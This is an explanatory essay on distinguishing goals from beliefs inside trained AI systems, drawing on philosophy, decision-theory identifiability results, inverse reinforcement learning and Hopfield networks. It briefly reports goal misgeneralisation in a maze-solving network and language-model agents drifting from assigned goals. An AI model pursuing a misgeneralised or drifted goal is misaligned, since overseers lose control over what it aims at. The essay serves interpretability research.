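# Telling stored goals from stored facts inside trained systems

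## What stored goals and stored facts are

A thermostat holds two temperatures, its reading of the room (say 60 degrees) and the setting on its dial (say 70). *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (Chalmers, 2025) treats the thermostat as a very simple case of a system with both a representation of how things are (the room is at 60) and a goal (the room is to be at 70). Both numbers are temperatures on the same scale, and only the way the mechanism uses them makes 70 the goal and 60 the representation of the room.

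The same distinction applies to trained AI systems, which hold far more information than a thermostat and have no labelled dial. A stored fact is information the system uses to describe how things are, while a stored goal is information it uses to select actions that bring about a state of affairs. Both can concern the same thing, and a network may encode them in much the same way, so finding a piece of information inside a system does not show whether it is a fact or a goal.

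### Content, attitude and direction of fit

Philosophers distinguish the content of such a state from the system's attitude to that content. The content is what the state is about, usually a proposition such as "the room is at 70 degrees". The attitude is how the system holds that content, such as a belief, a desire, an intention, or a supposition made for the sake of argument. Chalmers's main example is an AI system that represents a disaster, such as an earthquake or a war. A system that believes a war has broken out may be reporting the news, but having the war as a goal is much worse, even though the content is the same.

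Chalmers also explains why a list of the topics active in a system would not be informative enough. The concepts "kill" and "humans" could both be active whether the system represents that it should kill humans or that it should not. An observer needs whole propositions to tell these cases apart, and also needs the system's attitude toward each proposition. Chalmers imagines a log that would record both for a chess program. One line might read "Goal: I win this game of chess", and the next might record a judgment, held with 80 per cent confidence, that a certain queen move will win. The label at the start of each line gives the attitude, and the rest gives the content. Nobody has built such a log in any general form.

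Chalmers avoids the dispute over whether belief and desire require a mind by allowing "generalized" attitudes, which are states that need only play the right part in explaining what a system does. A thermostat or a neural network can have such attitudes without having any mental life.

Belief-like attitudes are usually distinguished from desire-like ones by direction of fit. The idea goes back to a 1957 example of Elizabeth Anscombe's, in which a man shops from a list while a detective writes down what he buys. Millikan (1995), in *Pushmi-Pullyu Representations*, retells it with a single grocery list that could be either a shopping list or an inventory. Suppose the list includes eggs but the bag has none. The error is in the bag's contents if the list is for shopping, and in the list if it is an inventory. As Thompson (1998) says in *Intention*, the detective corrects the mismatch by changing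 the list, and the shopper by changing what is in the basket. Millikan calls a representation "descriptive" if it is supposed to match the world and "directive" if the world is supposed to match it. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Propositional Attitudes* uses the same distinction to group believing with suspecting and expecting, and desiring with wishing and hoping.

The thermostat shows that whether a stored number is a goal or a fact depends on the wiring downstream, and little on the number itself. Suppose the dial is set to 70 and the thermometer reads 60. Normally, this gap switches on the furnace, and the reading climbs until it matches the dial, so the dial's number is a goal. If the furnace is disconnected and the same gap instead drives a small motor that turns the dial down, the dial falls to 60 and stops. The dial now works as a second thermometer, and its number is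 a fact about the room's temperature.

Direction of fit is easier to illustrate than to define. Michael Smith tried in 1994 to turn the metaphor into a description of how beliefs and desires behave. On his account, a belief that p tends to disappear when the person has a perception with the content that p is false, whereas a desire that p tends to survive that perception and dispose the person to make p true. Sobel and Copp (2001), in *Against direction of fit accounts of belief and desire*, find exceptions to both claims. An experienced driver who sees what looks like a puddle on a hot road still believes the road is dry. A fair-weather fan really wants the team to win, but stops wanting it once the team starts to lose. The obvious repair, requiring that the person accept the perception as accurate, makes the account of belief circular, because accepting a perception already involves believing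 something.

These objections count against direction of fit as a definition, but it can still serve as a rough guide. They also point to a practical difficulty in applying Smith's test to a machine, since one must first know which of its internal states count as its evidence about the world. With a thermostat, one can find this out by looking at the wiring. Millikan raises a different problem. She holds that there is no content without an attitude and that content is "an aspect of attitude". If that is right, a researcher cannot first work out what an internal state is about and then separately work out how the system holds it.

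### Weights, activations, probes and interventions

An artificial neural network is a long calculation on lists of numbers. An image or a sentence goes in as numbers, which pass through a series of layers and come out as numbers representing a choice, such as the next move or the next word. Each layer is made of many small units, which multiply each of their inputs by a fixed number, add up the results, and apply a simple rule, such as replacing anything below zero with zero. The multipliers are called weights, and the values the units compute are called activations.

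One unit is enough for a thermostat:

heat = max(0, w₁ × reading + w₂ × setting + b)

With w₁ = −1, w₂ = 1 and b = 0, a reading of 60 and a setting of 70 give 10, and the furnace runs. At a reading of 70, the result is 0 and the furnace stops. The constant b belongs to the unit, and people commonly count it among the weights.

In a real network, a training procedure rather than an engineer sets these values, adjusting them in small steps until the outputs score well on some measure. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the internals of neural networks, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) write that people specify how models learn but not what they learn. Once training ends, the weights normally stay fixed, while the activations change with every input. In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) study a maze-solving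 network with about 3.5 million weights. At one point roughly halfway through its calculation, the network has 32,768 activations, which it recomputes for each picture of a maze.

Chalmers maps this onto an older distinction in philosophy between dispositional states, which last, and occurrent states, such as a judgment someone is making at the moment. The belief that Paris is the capital of France is dispositional because people keep it while asleep. Chalmers suggests that a neural network's weights would encode lasting attitudes and its activations passing ones. The single unit above shows how this might work for a goal. The 70 arrived as an input, so a different input would have given the furnace a different target. If we removed that input and set b to 70, the unit would heat the room exactly as before, but its target would be built in.

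A representation here is an internal state that stands for something else, such as Paris or a cat, and not just any pattern of activity. Researchers gather evidence for representations in two main ways.

The first tool is the probe, a small classifier that researchers train on a network's activations. To find out whether a layer carries information about cats, they record its activations for pictures with and without cats, and train the classifier to tell the two sets apart. If the classifier does well on new pictures, the layer carries that information. Probes can also detect propositions. Chalmers describes an experiment by Kenneth Li and colleagues on a network trained to play the board game Othello, in which a probe could detect from the activations whether there was a black tile on the square e4. But Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025) stress in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*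 that probes detect correlations. The network itself may not use the information a probe detects.

Hence the second tool, the intervention, in which researchers deliberately change activations or weights and watch what the network then does. In the Othello case they altered the activity pattern for a black tile on e4 into the pattern for a white one, and the network's moves came to suit a board with a white tile there. A common form of intervention, steering, adds a chosen list of numbers v to the activations h at some layer:

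h′ = h + αv

Here α sets the strength. Researchers often obtain v by averaging the activations over examples of one behaviour and subtracting the average over examples of a contrasting behaviour. Barez and colleagues regard a consistent change in behaviour as evidence that the direction v causally influences it, but not as an explanation of the mechanism, since one intervention may disturb several things at once.

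Probes and interventions were not designed to reveal attitudes. A probe trained on the thermostat's unit could recover both the 60 and the 70 without showing which was the target, and Chalmers doubts that probing extends easily from beliefs to goals. Interventions help more, but their results also need careful interpretation. The furnace goes off if the reading of 60 is overwritten with 75, but also if the setting of 70 is overwritten with 55. The Othello intervention changed the network's moves by changing a fact about the board, so a change in behaviour is not enough to show that the altered state was a goal.

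### Three things called a goal

The word "goal" covers at least three different things in writing about AI.

A goal is often a target that someone has named in the input. Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, gave a language model a grid laid out as text and instructed it to move to the goal square, one step at a time. Changing the text changes the target without changing any weights. An agent can also drift from such a target. *Technical Report* (2025) studied how well language-model agents keep to an assigned goal. At the end of long simulations, the experimenters asked the agent to state the goal it was generally following. In runs where the agent had first worked under a different goal, the longer that first phase had lasted, the further its answers strayed from the assigned goal.

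A second meaning of "goal" is an aim that training has built into the weights, which the system applies to its inputs whether or not anyone mentions it. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) gives a fairly strict definition, under which a system plans towards internally represented goals if it consistently chooses its behaviour by predicting whether that behaviour will lead to some favoured set of outcomes. A single network could meet this definition by holding outcomes, predictions and plans implicitly in its weights and activations, without a separate component that stores the goal. The definition excludes the thermostat, which predicts nothing, whereas Chalmers's looser usage includes it. The claim that a network "has goals" can therefore be true under one usage and false under the other.

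The third is a habit, which is a response triggered by a situation rather than a goal. It can look purposeful because it used to be rewarded. *Context, attention, and the switch between habit and goal-direction in behavior* (Bouton, 2021) reviews a method psychologists use to distinguish habits from goal-directed behavior in rats. A rat learns to press a lever for food pellets. The experimenters then give it the pellets away from the lever and follow them with an injection that makes it sick, so it no longer wants them. Finally, they return the rat to the lever but deliver no pellets, so it cannot learn anything new from pressing. Some rats press much less, which suggests that they had been pressing to get the pellet. Others keep pressing, although they would reject the pellet if offered it. In one set of experiments, rats that could earn food every time a tone sounded formed a habit, while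 rats that could earn it on only half the tones stayed goal-directed.

The test can mislead if the pellets still appeal to the rat, because it may keep pressing to get them. Vázquez-Millán, Martínez-López and colleagues (2026) argue in *The evaluation of devaluation* that weak devaluation has led researchers to mistake goal-directed actions for habits.

In a trained network, an aim and a habit would both be stored in the weights, so their location does not distinguish them. In one version of the grid experiment, for example, Arghal and colleagues placed a key in a grid with no door for it to open. The model still picked up the key in 17 per cent of runs, and three quarters of its wasted moves were towards it. The researchers conjecture that the instruction in the prompt was competing with associations from training, such as the link between keys and progress in games. That is plausible, but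 it does not show whether the model had acquired something like an aim of collecting keys or only a tendency to step towards them.

Some philosophers doubt that such questions have a definite answer. In *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) ask what it takes for a mouse in a maze to want cheese: whether any cheese would do, whether the goal is really to stave off hunger, and whether wanting it tomorrow counts. They conclude that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively, and that a score reflects only how well a chosen formal model fits the system. They are right that the exact content of a goal can be vague. But the rat that stops pressing still differs from the rat that carries on, regardless of how precisely we describe the pellet.

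### Knowing where the target is

The word "goal" also causes confusion because it can mean either a target or the aim of reaching it. A system may store a target's location without trying to reach it, just as a night watchman knows where the safe is without trying to rob it.

The maze network of Mini and colleagues is the clearest case. In training, the target cheese was always in the top-right part of the maze. The researchers found eleven groups of activations that track the cheese's position, yet when they put the cheese elsewhere, the network sometimes went past it to the top-right corner. This is goal misgeneralisation, where, in new conditions, a system competently pursues a goal other than the one that training rewarded. Arghal and colleagues likewise trained probes that recover the approximate position of the goal square from the language model's activations. They rightly call this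 a belief about the environment, because although the task makes the square a goal, its coordinates are a fact that an agent could use to approach the square, avoid it or describe it to someone else.

The difference between stored goals and stored facts matters most when a system meets conditions it did not meet in training. Better information should help a system that fails because it has the facts wrong, but may make matters worse if the system is competently pursuing the wrong goal. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* points out that a planner with a biased measure of success will plan more competently towards the wrong goal if it is given a more accurate model of the world.

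## Why behaviour alone does not separate beliefs from goals

Someone who takes an umbrella out on a cloudy morning may expect rain, or may doubt that it will rain but hate getting wet. Because the choice depends on both a belief and a desire, an observer who sees only the choice can explain it by a stronger belief and a weaker desire, or the reverse. Watching on more mornings helps, but even an observer who knew all of the person's preferences could divide them into beliefs and desires in more than one way. If the observer cannot assume that the person is rational, far more divisions are possible. This is a problem of identifiability, which means whether the evidence determines a single answer.

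### The Jeffrey-Bolker result

The amount of freedom is known exactly for the decision theory of the philosopher Richard Jeffrey, whose axioms the mathematician Ethan Bolker worked out in the 1960s. Broome (1990), in *Bolker-Jeffrey Expected Utility Theory and Axiomatic Utilitarianism*, explains it for economists. An agent in this theory has preferences among events, including its own actions. Each event A has a probability P(A) and a desirability V(A), which is how good things would be on average if A happened. Multiplying the two gives Q(A) = P(A) × V(A), which adds up in the same way as probability. If A and B cannot both happen, then

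P(A or B) = P(A) + P(B)

Q(A or B) = Q(A) + Q(B)

We can therefore draw each event as an arrow on a graph, from the origin to a point P to the right and Q up (or down, if the event is bad). The arrow's slope is Q/P, which is V, and the agent prefers the event whose arrow has the greater slope.

Many changes to the graph leave the order of the slopes alone. Suppose we replace P and Q with

P′ = dP + cQ

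Q′ = bP + aQ

The agent prefers B to A exactly when P(A)Q(B) − Q(A)P(B) is positive, and the replacement multiplies this number by ad − bc. So every preference stays the same if ad − bc is positive and every event keeps a positive probability. Bolker proved that these are the only changes that preserve every preference, once we scale them so that the probabilities still sum to 1. In most decision theories, an observer can choose only the unit and zero point of V. Here V can change in more ways, and P changes with it.

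Turning the whole graph about its origin is called a Jeffrey-Bolker rotation. Suppose an agent stands at a fork and thinks two possibilities equally likely. In Left World, the left path leads to a rich city, worth 1, and the right path to bandits, worth −1. In Right World, the right path leads to a pleasant village, worth 0.5, and the left path to a swamp, worth −0.5. The agent has not yet decided, and gives each of the four combinations a probability of 0.25. Going left is then worth 0.25 on average and going right −0.25. A rotation of 30 degrees gives

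P′ = 0.866P − 0.5Q

Q′ = 0.5P + 0.866Q

The new probabilities sum to 0.866, so we divide both P′ and Q′ by that number, which does not affect the slopes.

| Event | Probability before | Value before | Probability after | Value after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left path in Left World | 0.25 | 1 | 0.11 | 3.73 |
| Right path in Left World | 0.25 | −1 | 0.39 | −0.27 |
| Left path in Right World | 0.25 | −0.5 | 0.32 | 0.06 |
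| Right path in Right World | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.18 | 1.51 |
| Left path | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.43 | 0.97 |
| Right path | 0.5 | −0.25 | 0.57 | 0.29 |

Going left is still better than going right, but the table now describes a rather different agent. The difference in value between the paths has grown from 2 to 4 in Left World, and from 1 to about 1.45 in Right World. The agent also treats its own choice as evidence. If it goes left, it thinks there is only a 25 per cent chance that it is in Left World, where the city is, and if it goes right, a 69 per cent chance. It is more pessimistic about going left than the original agent, but it also cares much more about the city, which compensates. We cannot distinguish the two agents by their preferences among these events.

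The rotation has to be less than 45 degrees, because at 45 degrees the arrow for the city would point straight up, giving the city a probability of zero. Events that are neither better nor worse than average keep their probabilities, so each world stays at 0.5. If an agent's values are unbounded in both directions, any change would make some probabilities negative, so the preferences do fix the probabilities in that case, as Broome notes.

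### What richer evidence assumes

The rotated agent seems odd because it thinks its choice of path is connected with which world it is in. An observer might reject the rotated description for that reason, and this would work here because any change that alters the probabilities in this example also creates such a connection. The statistician Leonard Savage built a similar requirement into his 1954 theory, in which preferences do fix a unique probability function. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* points out that the observer must then know in advance which states of the world the agent considers independent of its actions, which already requires knowing some of the agent's beliefs.

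Savage's theory infers beliefs from bets. If an agent would rather win a prize on heads than the same prize on tails, it presumably thinks heads more likely. This inference assumes that the agent values the prize equally either way. Suppose an agent is indifferent between receiving a token if it rains and receiving one if it stays dry. It may think rain and dry weather equally likely, or it may give rain a probability of one third and value the token twice as much in the rain, since 1/3 × 2 = 2/3 × 1.

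The usual remedy is to describe outcomes so fully that nothing about the state can affect their value, as in "drinking lemonade in hot weather". But Savage's theory also requires the agent to have preferences over every possible assignment of outcomes to states, including one where the agent drinks lemonade in hot weather when the weather is cold. Since that combination is impossible, it is hard to see what a preference about it would be, or what behaviour would reveal it.

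Joyce (1999), in *A Representation Theorem for Causal Decision Theory*, starts instead with two rankings, one of what the agent prefers and one of what it considers more likely. If both are complete and satisfy his axioms, together they fix a single probability function and leave only the unit and zero point of desirability open. Joyce thinks it is a mistake to derive the rules of rational belief from those of rational desire. This is reasonable, but it means that we must use something other than the agent's preferences to find out what it considers likely. Elliott (2024), in *Measurement of Subjective Probability*, calls approaches that measure belief through comparative confidence "epistemic" and those that go through choice "decision-theoretic". We can ask a person how confident they are, but with a neural network we must either trust its answer or look inside it.

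A third way is to ask about conditionals. *The Representation of Beliefs and Desires Within Decision Theory* (1997) treats Bolker's result as a formal version of the gap between observed behaviour and the attitudes behind it, and closes the gap with choices among conditional options. Bradley (2006), in *A Unified Bayesian Decision Theory*, develops a theory of this kind. If we set the desirability of a certain truth at zero, then

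V(if f, then h) = P(f) × [V(f and h) − V(f)]

Here P(f) affects the desirability of the conditional separately, so a preference about the conditional carries information about the belief.

This settles the case at the fork, where the original agent is indifferent but the rotated agent is not. For the original agent, "if this is Right World, I take the right path" is worth 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, the same as going left. For the rotated agent, the conditional is worth 0.47 and going left is worth 0.39, both measured relative to the value of a proposition certain to be true.

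Bradley's approach relies on Adams' Thesis, the assumption that a rational agent's confidence in "if f, then h" equals the probability of h given f. David Lewis and others have shown that this cannot hold if conditionals obey the ordinary logic of propositions, so Bradley uses a different logic for conditionals. An observer must also be able to offer the agent conditional options, and the agent's preferences among them must be coherent.

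### Could a goal be a belief about what is good?

All these theories treat beliefs and desires as separate. If desiring something were just believing it good, a system's goals would be among its beliefs, and researchers would have only one kind of state to look for. Lewis argued in 1988 that this idea, which he called "desire as belief", contradicts standard decision theory. *Desire, Expectation and Invariance* (2015) reconstructs the simplest version of his argument. Here Å stands for the claim that A is good, and desirability runs from 0 to 1.

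1. According to desire as belief, a rational agent desires A exactly as much as it believes A to be good, so V(A) = P(Å).
2. Lewis assumes Invariance, which holds that learning that A is true does not change how desirable A is.
3. It follows that learning A cannot change the probability that A is good, so P(Å) = P(Å given A).
4. Now the agent learns that at least one of A and Å is true. P(Å) goes up, but P(Å given A) stays the same, so the equation in step 3 no longer holds.

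For example, suppose A and Å are independent and each has a probability of one half. The news that at least one of them is true raises the probability of Å to two thirds, but the probability of Å given A is still one half. The agent would have to desire A to degree two thirds and to degree one half at once.

The weak point is Invariance, the assumption that learning A leaves V(A) unchanged. In Jeffrey's theory, desirability measures how welcome the news of an event would be, and news that one already expects makes little difference. Someone who is almost sure of surviving the day will not be thrilled to hear that they will. As A becomes certain, its desirability approaches that of a certain truth, so learning A normally changes V(A). Lewis defended Invariance by considering possibilities so fully specified that each includes the facts about its own goodness. *Desire, Expectation and Invariance*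 replies that this requires propositions that describe their own goodness, which a defender of desire as belief need not accept.

The same paper has a different objection to the simple thesis. Two friends, Ann and Bob, have fallen overboard, and you are 95 per cent sure that saving Ann would be good. Saving both seems about twice as desirable as saving her alone, so you would have to be 190 per cent sure that saving both would be good. The trouble is that the thesis allows only two levels of goodness. John Broome proposed in 1991 that an agent should instead desire A to the degree that it expects goodness from A:

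V(A) = Σ i × P(the world is good to degree i, given A)

This handles Ann and Bob. It is also consistent with Jeffrey's theory, as long as the set of worlds that count as good to degree i can change as the agent learns. Alan Hájek and Philip Pettit had already suggested that goodness depends on the agent's attitudes in this way.

This does not remove the need to tell goals from facts. On the paper's interpretation, desire as belief is a rule about how a rational agent's desires should line up with its beliefs, and a trained system might break that rule. A language model could store the claim that honesty is good and use it to answer ethics questions without choosing any action because of it. The rotations also apply to Broome's version, because it restates Jeffrey's formula. Both agents at the fork therefore satisfy it, each with its own probabilities and levels of goodness.

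### When the agent may be irrational

So far the agent has been coherent, but real agents forget things, plan badly and believe falsehoods. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, ask what an observer can infer about such an agent. They suppose that the observer knows the environment perfectly and knows the agent's policy π, which gives the agent's action in every situation, so further watching would teach the observer nothing.

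An agent can be modelled as a reward function R, which assigns a number between −1 and 1 to each action in each situation, and a planner p, which turns a reward function into a policy. The planner contains all the agent's skills and biases, including its false beliefs. The pair (p, R) fits the agent's observed policy π if p(R) = π. For any π and any R, some planner fits, because one can define a planner that ignores R and always produces π. So behaviour alone does not exclude any reward function.

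An observer would naturally hope to exclude the silly pairs by preferring simple explanations. Consider a strong chess player. The sensible explanation is that it wants to win and plans well, but the following also fit every move it makes:

- It wants nothing at all, and its planner is a fixed list of moves.
- It gets a reward of 1 for each move that it in fact makes and 0 for any other, and always takes the move with the highest immediate reward.
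- It gets a penalty of 1 for each move that it in fact makes and none for any other, and always takes the move with the lowest immediate reward.

Armstrong and Mindermann call these pairs degenerate and show that a preference for simplicity does not rule them out. They measure a pair's complexity by the length of the shortest program that produces it. Any pair that fits the behaviour must contain enough information to produce the policy, because applying the planner p to the reward function R gives the policy. So no pair can be much simpler than the policy. Each degenerate pair takes only a few more lines of code than the policy, so its complexity is very near the minimum. They argue that the sensible pair is probably more complex, because it must also record how far each action falls short of what the agent wants, and why.

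That last step is a conjecture, and the whole argument depends on using a reasonable programming language, since one could always invent a language that gives the sensible pair a one-letter name. But even without the conjecture, simplicity fails to single out the sensible pair. If we reverse both parts of that pair, the player wants to lose but plans in a way that defeats that goal. The two reversals cancel, so the player makes the same moves, and the program is hardly any longer.

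Mistaking beliefs for goals can have serious consequences if a machine acts on the mistake. For any policy the machine follows, there is some reward function under which its regret is at least half the largest possible, where regret is the value it loses compared with the best policy.

The degenerate pairs are worth taking seriously as explanations of trained networks. A network might follow a fixed list of moves, much as the rats pressed the lever out of habit. Some reinforcement-learning agents also cache a value for each action, which is close to the second explanation.

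People infer each other's preferences all the time and often agree, so they must share assumptions about what others want and how others reason. The theorem shows that these assumptions cannot come from observation and a bias toward simple explanations alone, but Armstrong and Mindermann do not conclude that inferring preferences is hopeless.

### Assuming a planner

*Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2016) shows how much one can infer after making some of these assumptions explicit. Its simulated agents walk around a small grid of streets looking for somewhere to eat. An agent chooses an action with a probability proportional to exp(α × expected utility), so its choices are random when α = 0 and nearly always the best available when α is large. The agent may have false beliefs about which places are open. It may also discount a meal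 at delay d by a factor of 1/(1 + kd), which makes nearby treats tempting. A program starts by treating a range of possible utilities, beliefs, discount rates and noise levels as equally likely, then works out which combinations best explain the agent's route.

In one case, an agent takes a long route to a vegetarian cafe. The short route goes past a donut shop, so the agent may have been avoiding temptation. But the long route goes past a noodle shop, which is closed. If the agent was fairly sure that the noodle shop was open, the best explanation is that it wanted noodles and settled for the cafe. Otherwise, the route is no evidence of how much it likes noodles. A program that infers beliefs and preferences from the route can report how plausible each combination is instead of choosing one. People who wrote their own explanations of the route also mentioned the noodle shop.

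In another test, the agent eats donuts twice and eats at the cafe once. The program gives a probability of 0.59 that the agent prefers the cafe, because the detour suggests that it was trying to resist the donuts. Of 50 people who saw the same three journeys, 54 per cent agreed, plus or minus 7 percentage points. This result is weak because the margin includes an even split. Still, it counts against the simple rule that people prefer whatever they choose most often.

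This does not contradict the theorem, because an agent whose choices follow this formula cannot systematically work against its own utilities, so the formula excludes the reversed planner. Evans and colleagues also judge their program by how well it matches human judgments, which rely on assumptions that people share about one another. Those assumptions may be a poor guide to a neural network, which need not have human temptations or make human mistakes.

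### Choosing the tests and predicting new behaviour

An observer can also learn more by choosing the situations the agent faces, as the researchers did when they moved the cheese in the maze. *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin and Singh, 2016) studies such experiments in general. Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward function from behaviour, usually by assuming that the behaviour is optimal.

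Amin and Singh distinguish two reasons why behaviour may not identify a unique reward function. Representational unidentifiability arises because some reward functions are equivalent, as when one adds a constant to every reward or doubles them all, and it is harmless. Experimental unidentifiability arises because the environments tried so far do not separate reward functions that are not equivalent, and observing the agent in more environments can fix this. If the observer can choose the environments freely, the number needed grows only with log(d/ε), where d is the size of the problem and ε the permitted error. For observers with a limited choice, Amin and Singh give a procedure that picks whichever environment should eliminate the most remaining reward functions. In a simple maze, it did much better than methods that use behaviour from a single environment.

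But their agent acts optimally in every environment, so it must in effect have true beliefs about each of them. With the beliefs fixed, its choices reveal its goals. An agent that heads for the wrong place because it is mistaken or clumsy would mislead the observer about its goals. This is also why some measures of goal-directedness take capability into account. Armstrong and Mindermann point out that if an agent's rationality is unknown, even observing it in a great many environments may not be enough to identify its goals.

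In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) consider the opposite case, in which the observer knows what the agent is trying to maximise but not what it believes. They assume that the agent chooses its actions using a causal model of the world, and that this model is "grounded", meaning that the agent is right about what each of its decisions would lead to in the training environment. Even so, its behaviour in training may not determine what it will do in other environments.

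Their example is a medical AI that chooses between two treatments, A and B. There are five equally common kinds of patient, two of which have healthy blood pressure. A helps one of those two kinds, and B helps both. Each treatment also helps one of the other three kinds. Overall, B helps 60 per cent of patients and A helps 40 per cent, so the AI prescribes B.

Now suppose that every patient also takes a second drug that makes their blood pressure healthy. The training data contain no information about how the other three kinds of patient would respond to A or B once their blood pressure is healthy. Under one causal model that fits all the data, B would now help 80 per cent of patients and A only 20 per cent, while under another that fits equally well, B would help 40 per cent and A 80 per cent. The AI could have learned either model, so we cannot tell which treatment it would choose.

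Bellot and colleagues work out how wide the uncertainty is. Among the two kinds of patient whose response is known, B's advantage amounts to 20 per cent of all patients. The other three kinds make up 60 per cent, and could all count for B or all count against it. In the AI's own estimation, therefore, B's advantage over A lies between −0.4 and 0.8. To rule out a decision in advance, the whole range must fall on one side of zero. When the outcome is simply success or failure and nothing else about the case is known, an observer can rule out a decision d* under a new condition z only if some other decision d satisfies

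P(z and success, under d) + P(z and failure, under d*) > 1

Here the sum is 0.6 for ruling out A and 0.2 for ruling out B. It can exceed 1 only if the new condition was already common in training, so the predictions are weakest for conditions that were rare in training, where they would be most useful. The paper also proves that behaviour alone cannot reveal whether an AI considers its own decisions fair or harmful. These limits apply even to an observer who knows the agent's goal and can rely on its competence.

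### What access to internals could add

These results assume that the observer has only behaviour or preferences as evidence. Two systems with the same policy can still work differently inside. For example, one might predict the result of each chess move, score the results and take the best, while the other looks up the same moves in a fixed list. Researchers who found such predictions inside a network would have good reason to reject the idea that it uses a list. They might also read the network's degree of confidence directly, which would supply the second ranking that Joyce needs.

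To tell the two agents apart, a probe would have to measure how likely each agent thinks Left World is if it goes left. That probability would be 0.5 in one agent and 0.25 in the other. A probe for "this is Left World" would not distinguish them, because at the fork both agents give each world a probability of 0.5.

Even this could fail. Suppose one linear probe, which takes a weighted sum of activations, can read P for every event, and another can read Q. The rotated P′ and Q′ are weighted sums of P and Q, so linear probes could read them from the same activations just as well. The probes' success therefore does not show whether the network uses P or P′ as its probabilities. Researchers could compare both with the true frequencies in training and choose the better match, but that assumes the network's beliefs are accurate, much as Bellot and colleagues assume grounding.

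Examining a chess program's internals does not by itself rule out the reversed description of its goals. If a circuit scores each move and picks the one with the highest score, one can still describe it as disliking high scores and consistently choosing what it dislikes. The meaning of "goal" excludes this description, because the circuit uses its scores to select moves that win, which makes winning its stored goal. Researchers can examine the internals to see how the circuit uses the scores, but they must already have decided which uses make a state a goal and which make it a belief.

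## Attractor networks that hold a memory or an objective

In a chess program that scores each move and picks the best, a researcher can see which numbers determine the choice. A Hopfield network, which the physicist John Hopfield described in 1982, has no separate part for making the choice, because every unit connects to every other and they all follow one rule. People have used these networks both to store memories and to solve problems, and the same set of weights can serve either purpose. The networks can be small enough to work through by hand, so we can check how much we could learn from complete knowledge of a system's internals.

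### How a Hopfield network settles

A Hopfield network has N units, each of which is either +1 or −1. The weight wᵢⱼ connects unit i to unit j. The weights are symmetric, so wᵢⱼ = wⱼᵢ, and no unit connects to itself. A positive weight pushes two units towards the same value, and a negative weight pushes them towards opposite values. To run the network, we pick a unit at random and add up its inputs:

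hᵢ = Σⱼ wᵢⱼ sⱼ

The unit becomes −1 if this total is negative and +1 otherwise. Then we pick another unit and repeat.

To see where this leads, we give every state of the network a number, its energy:

E = −½ Σᵢ Σⱼ wᵢⱼ sᵢ sⱼ

A pair of units lowers the energy if their values match and their weight is positive, or if their values differ and their weight is negative. Otherwise it raises the energy. When unit i flips, its new value has the same sign as hᵢ, so the energy changes by −2|hᵢ|. An update therefore never increases the energy. Since there are only 2ᴺ states, the energy cannot keep falling. A unit whose total hᵢ is exactly zero can flip only from −1 to +1, so ties cannot cause endless flipping either. The network must therefore reach a state that no update changes.

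Such a state is an attractor, because the network tends to return to it after a small disturbance. People often picture the energy as a landscape and the network as a ball rolling into a valley. The starting points that lead to a given valley form its basin. This picture depends on the weights being symmetric. *Memory and Attractor Dynamics*, a chapter of the textbook *Neuronal Dynamics*, explains that networks with asymmetric connections can still have attractors, although this energy function no longer applies.

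### Storing a pattern and solving a problem

Hopfield's 1982 network was a memory. To store a pattern z, such as the black and white pixels of a letter, we set each weight to the product of the two units' values in that pattern. For several patterns, we add the products:

wᵢⱼ = Σₖ zᵢᵏ zⱼᵏ

This is the Hebb rule, named after the psychologist Donald Hebb, who proposed in 1949 that a connection between neurons grows stronger when they fire together. Each stored pattern becomes an attractor, as long as there are not too many. If we start the network from a smudged version of a stored letter A, the updates correct the wrong pixels until the A is restored.

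A network of N units can hold about 0.14N random patterns if we tolerate small errors in recall, according to earlier results surveyed in Ramsauer, Schäfl and colleagues (2020), *Hopfield Networks is All You Need*. With 1,000 units, that is about 140 patterns. If recall has to be perfect, the limit is lower and grows only in proportion to N/log N. The Hebb rule also creates attractors that nobody stored, known as spurious memories. The reverse of every stored pattern is one of them, because reversing all the units leaves the product of each pair of units the same.

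In 1985 Hopfield and David Tank used the same kind of network to solve problems including the travelling salesperson problem, which is to find the shortest route that visits each of n cities once. Their network has n² units, each standing for a statement such as "city B comes first". A unit is 1 if its statement is true of the route and 0 if it is not. They chose the weights so that the energy rises when a city appears twice, when two cities share a position, or when the route has too many or too few steps. For a valid route, the energy is the route's length times a constant λ. With ten cities, the network reached one of the two shortest routes in only about half of the trials, because it often got stuck in a local energy minimum that was not the lowest.

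In *Untapped Potential in Self-Optimization of Hopfield Networks*, Weber, Guckelsberger and Froese (2025) explain that someone storing memories knows where the valleys in the network's energy landscape should be and builds the landscape around them, while someone solving a problem knows only what properties a good valley must have and runs the network to find one.

Even in the second use, the weights contain facts as well as requirements. The weight between "B comes first" and "D comes second" is

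w = −c − λ × (distance from B to D)

where c comes from the penalty for having the wrong number of steps. The distance is a fact about the map, while λ reflects how much a short route matters. If we double every distance and halve λ, no weight changes. Someone who could read every weight would still not know whether the cities were far apart or the designer cared a great deal about short routes.

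### One network, two descriptions

Four units are enough for a memory and an objective to coincide completely. Suppose we store the pattern (+1, −1, +1, −1). The Hebb rule gives these weights:

| | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Unit 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unit 1 | 0 | −1 | +1 | −1 |
| Unit 2 | −1 | 0 | −1 | +1 |
| Unit 3 | +1 | −1 | 0 | −1 |
| Unit 4 | −1 | +1 | −1 | 0 |

Now forget the pattern and place the units at the corners of a square, numbered in order around it. We want neighbours to differ and opposite corners to match, which makes six requirements. For a pair that should differ, we add a penalty of 1 + sᵢsⱼ, which is 2 if they match and 0 if they differ. For a pair that should match, we add 1 − sᵢsⱼ. The total penalty is

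6 + s₁s₂ + s₂s₃ + s₃s₄ + s₄s₁ − s₁s₃ − s₂s₄

Apart from the constant 6, this is the energy of a network with a weight of −1 between neighbours and +1 between opposite corners, which are the weights in the table.

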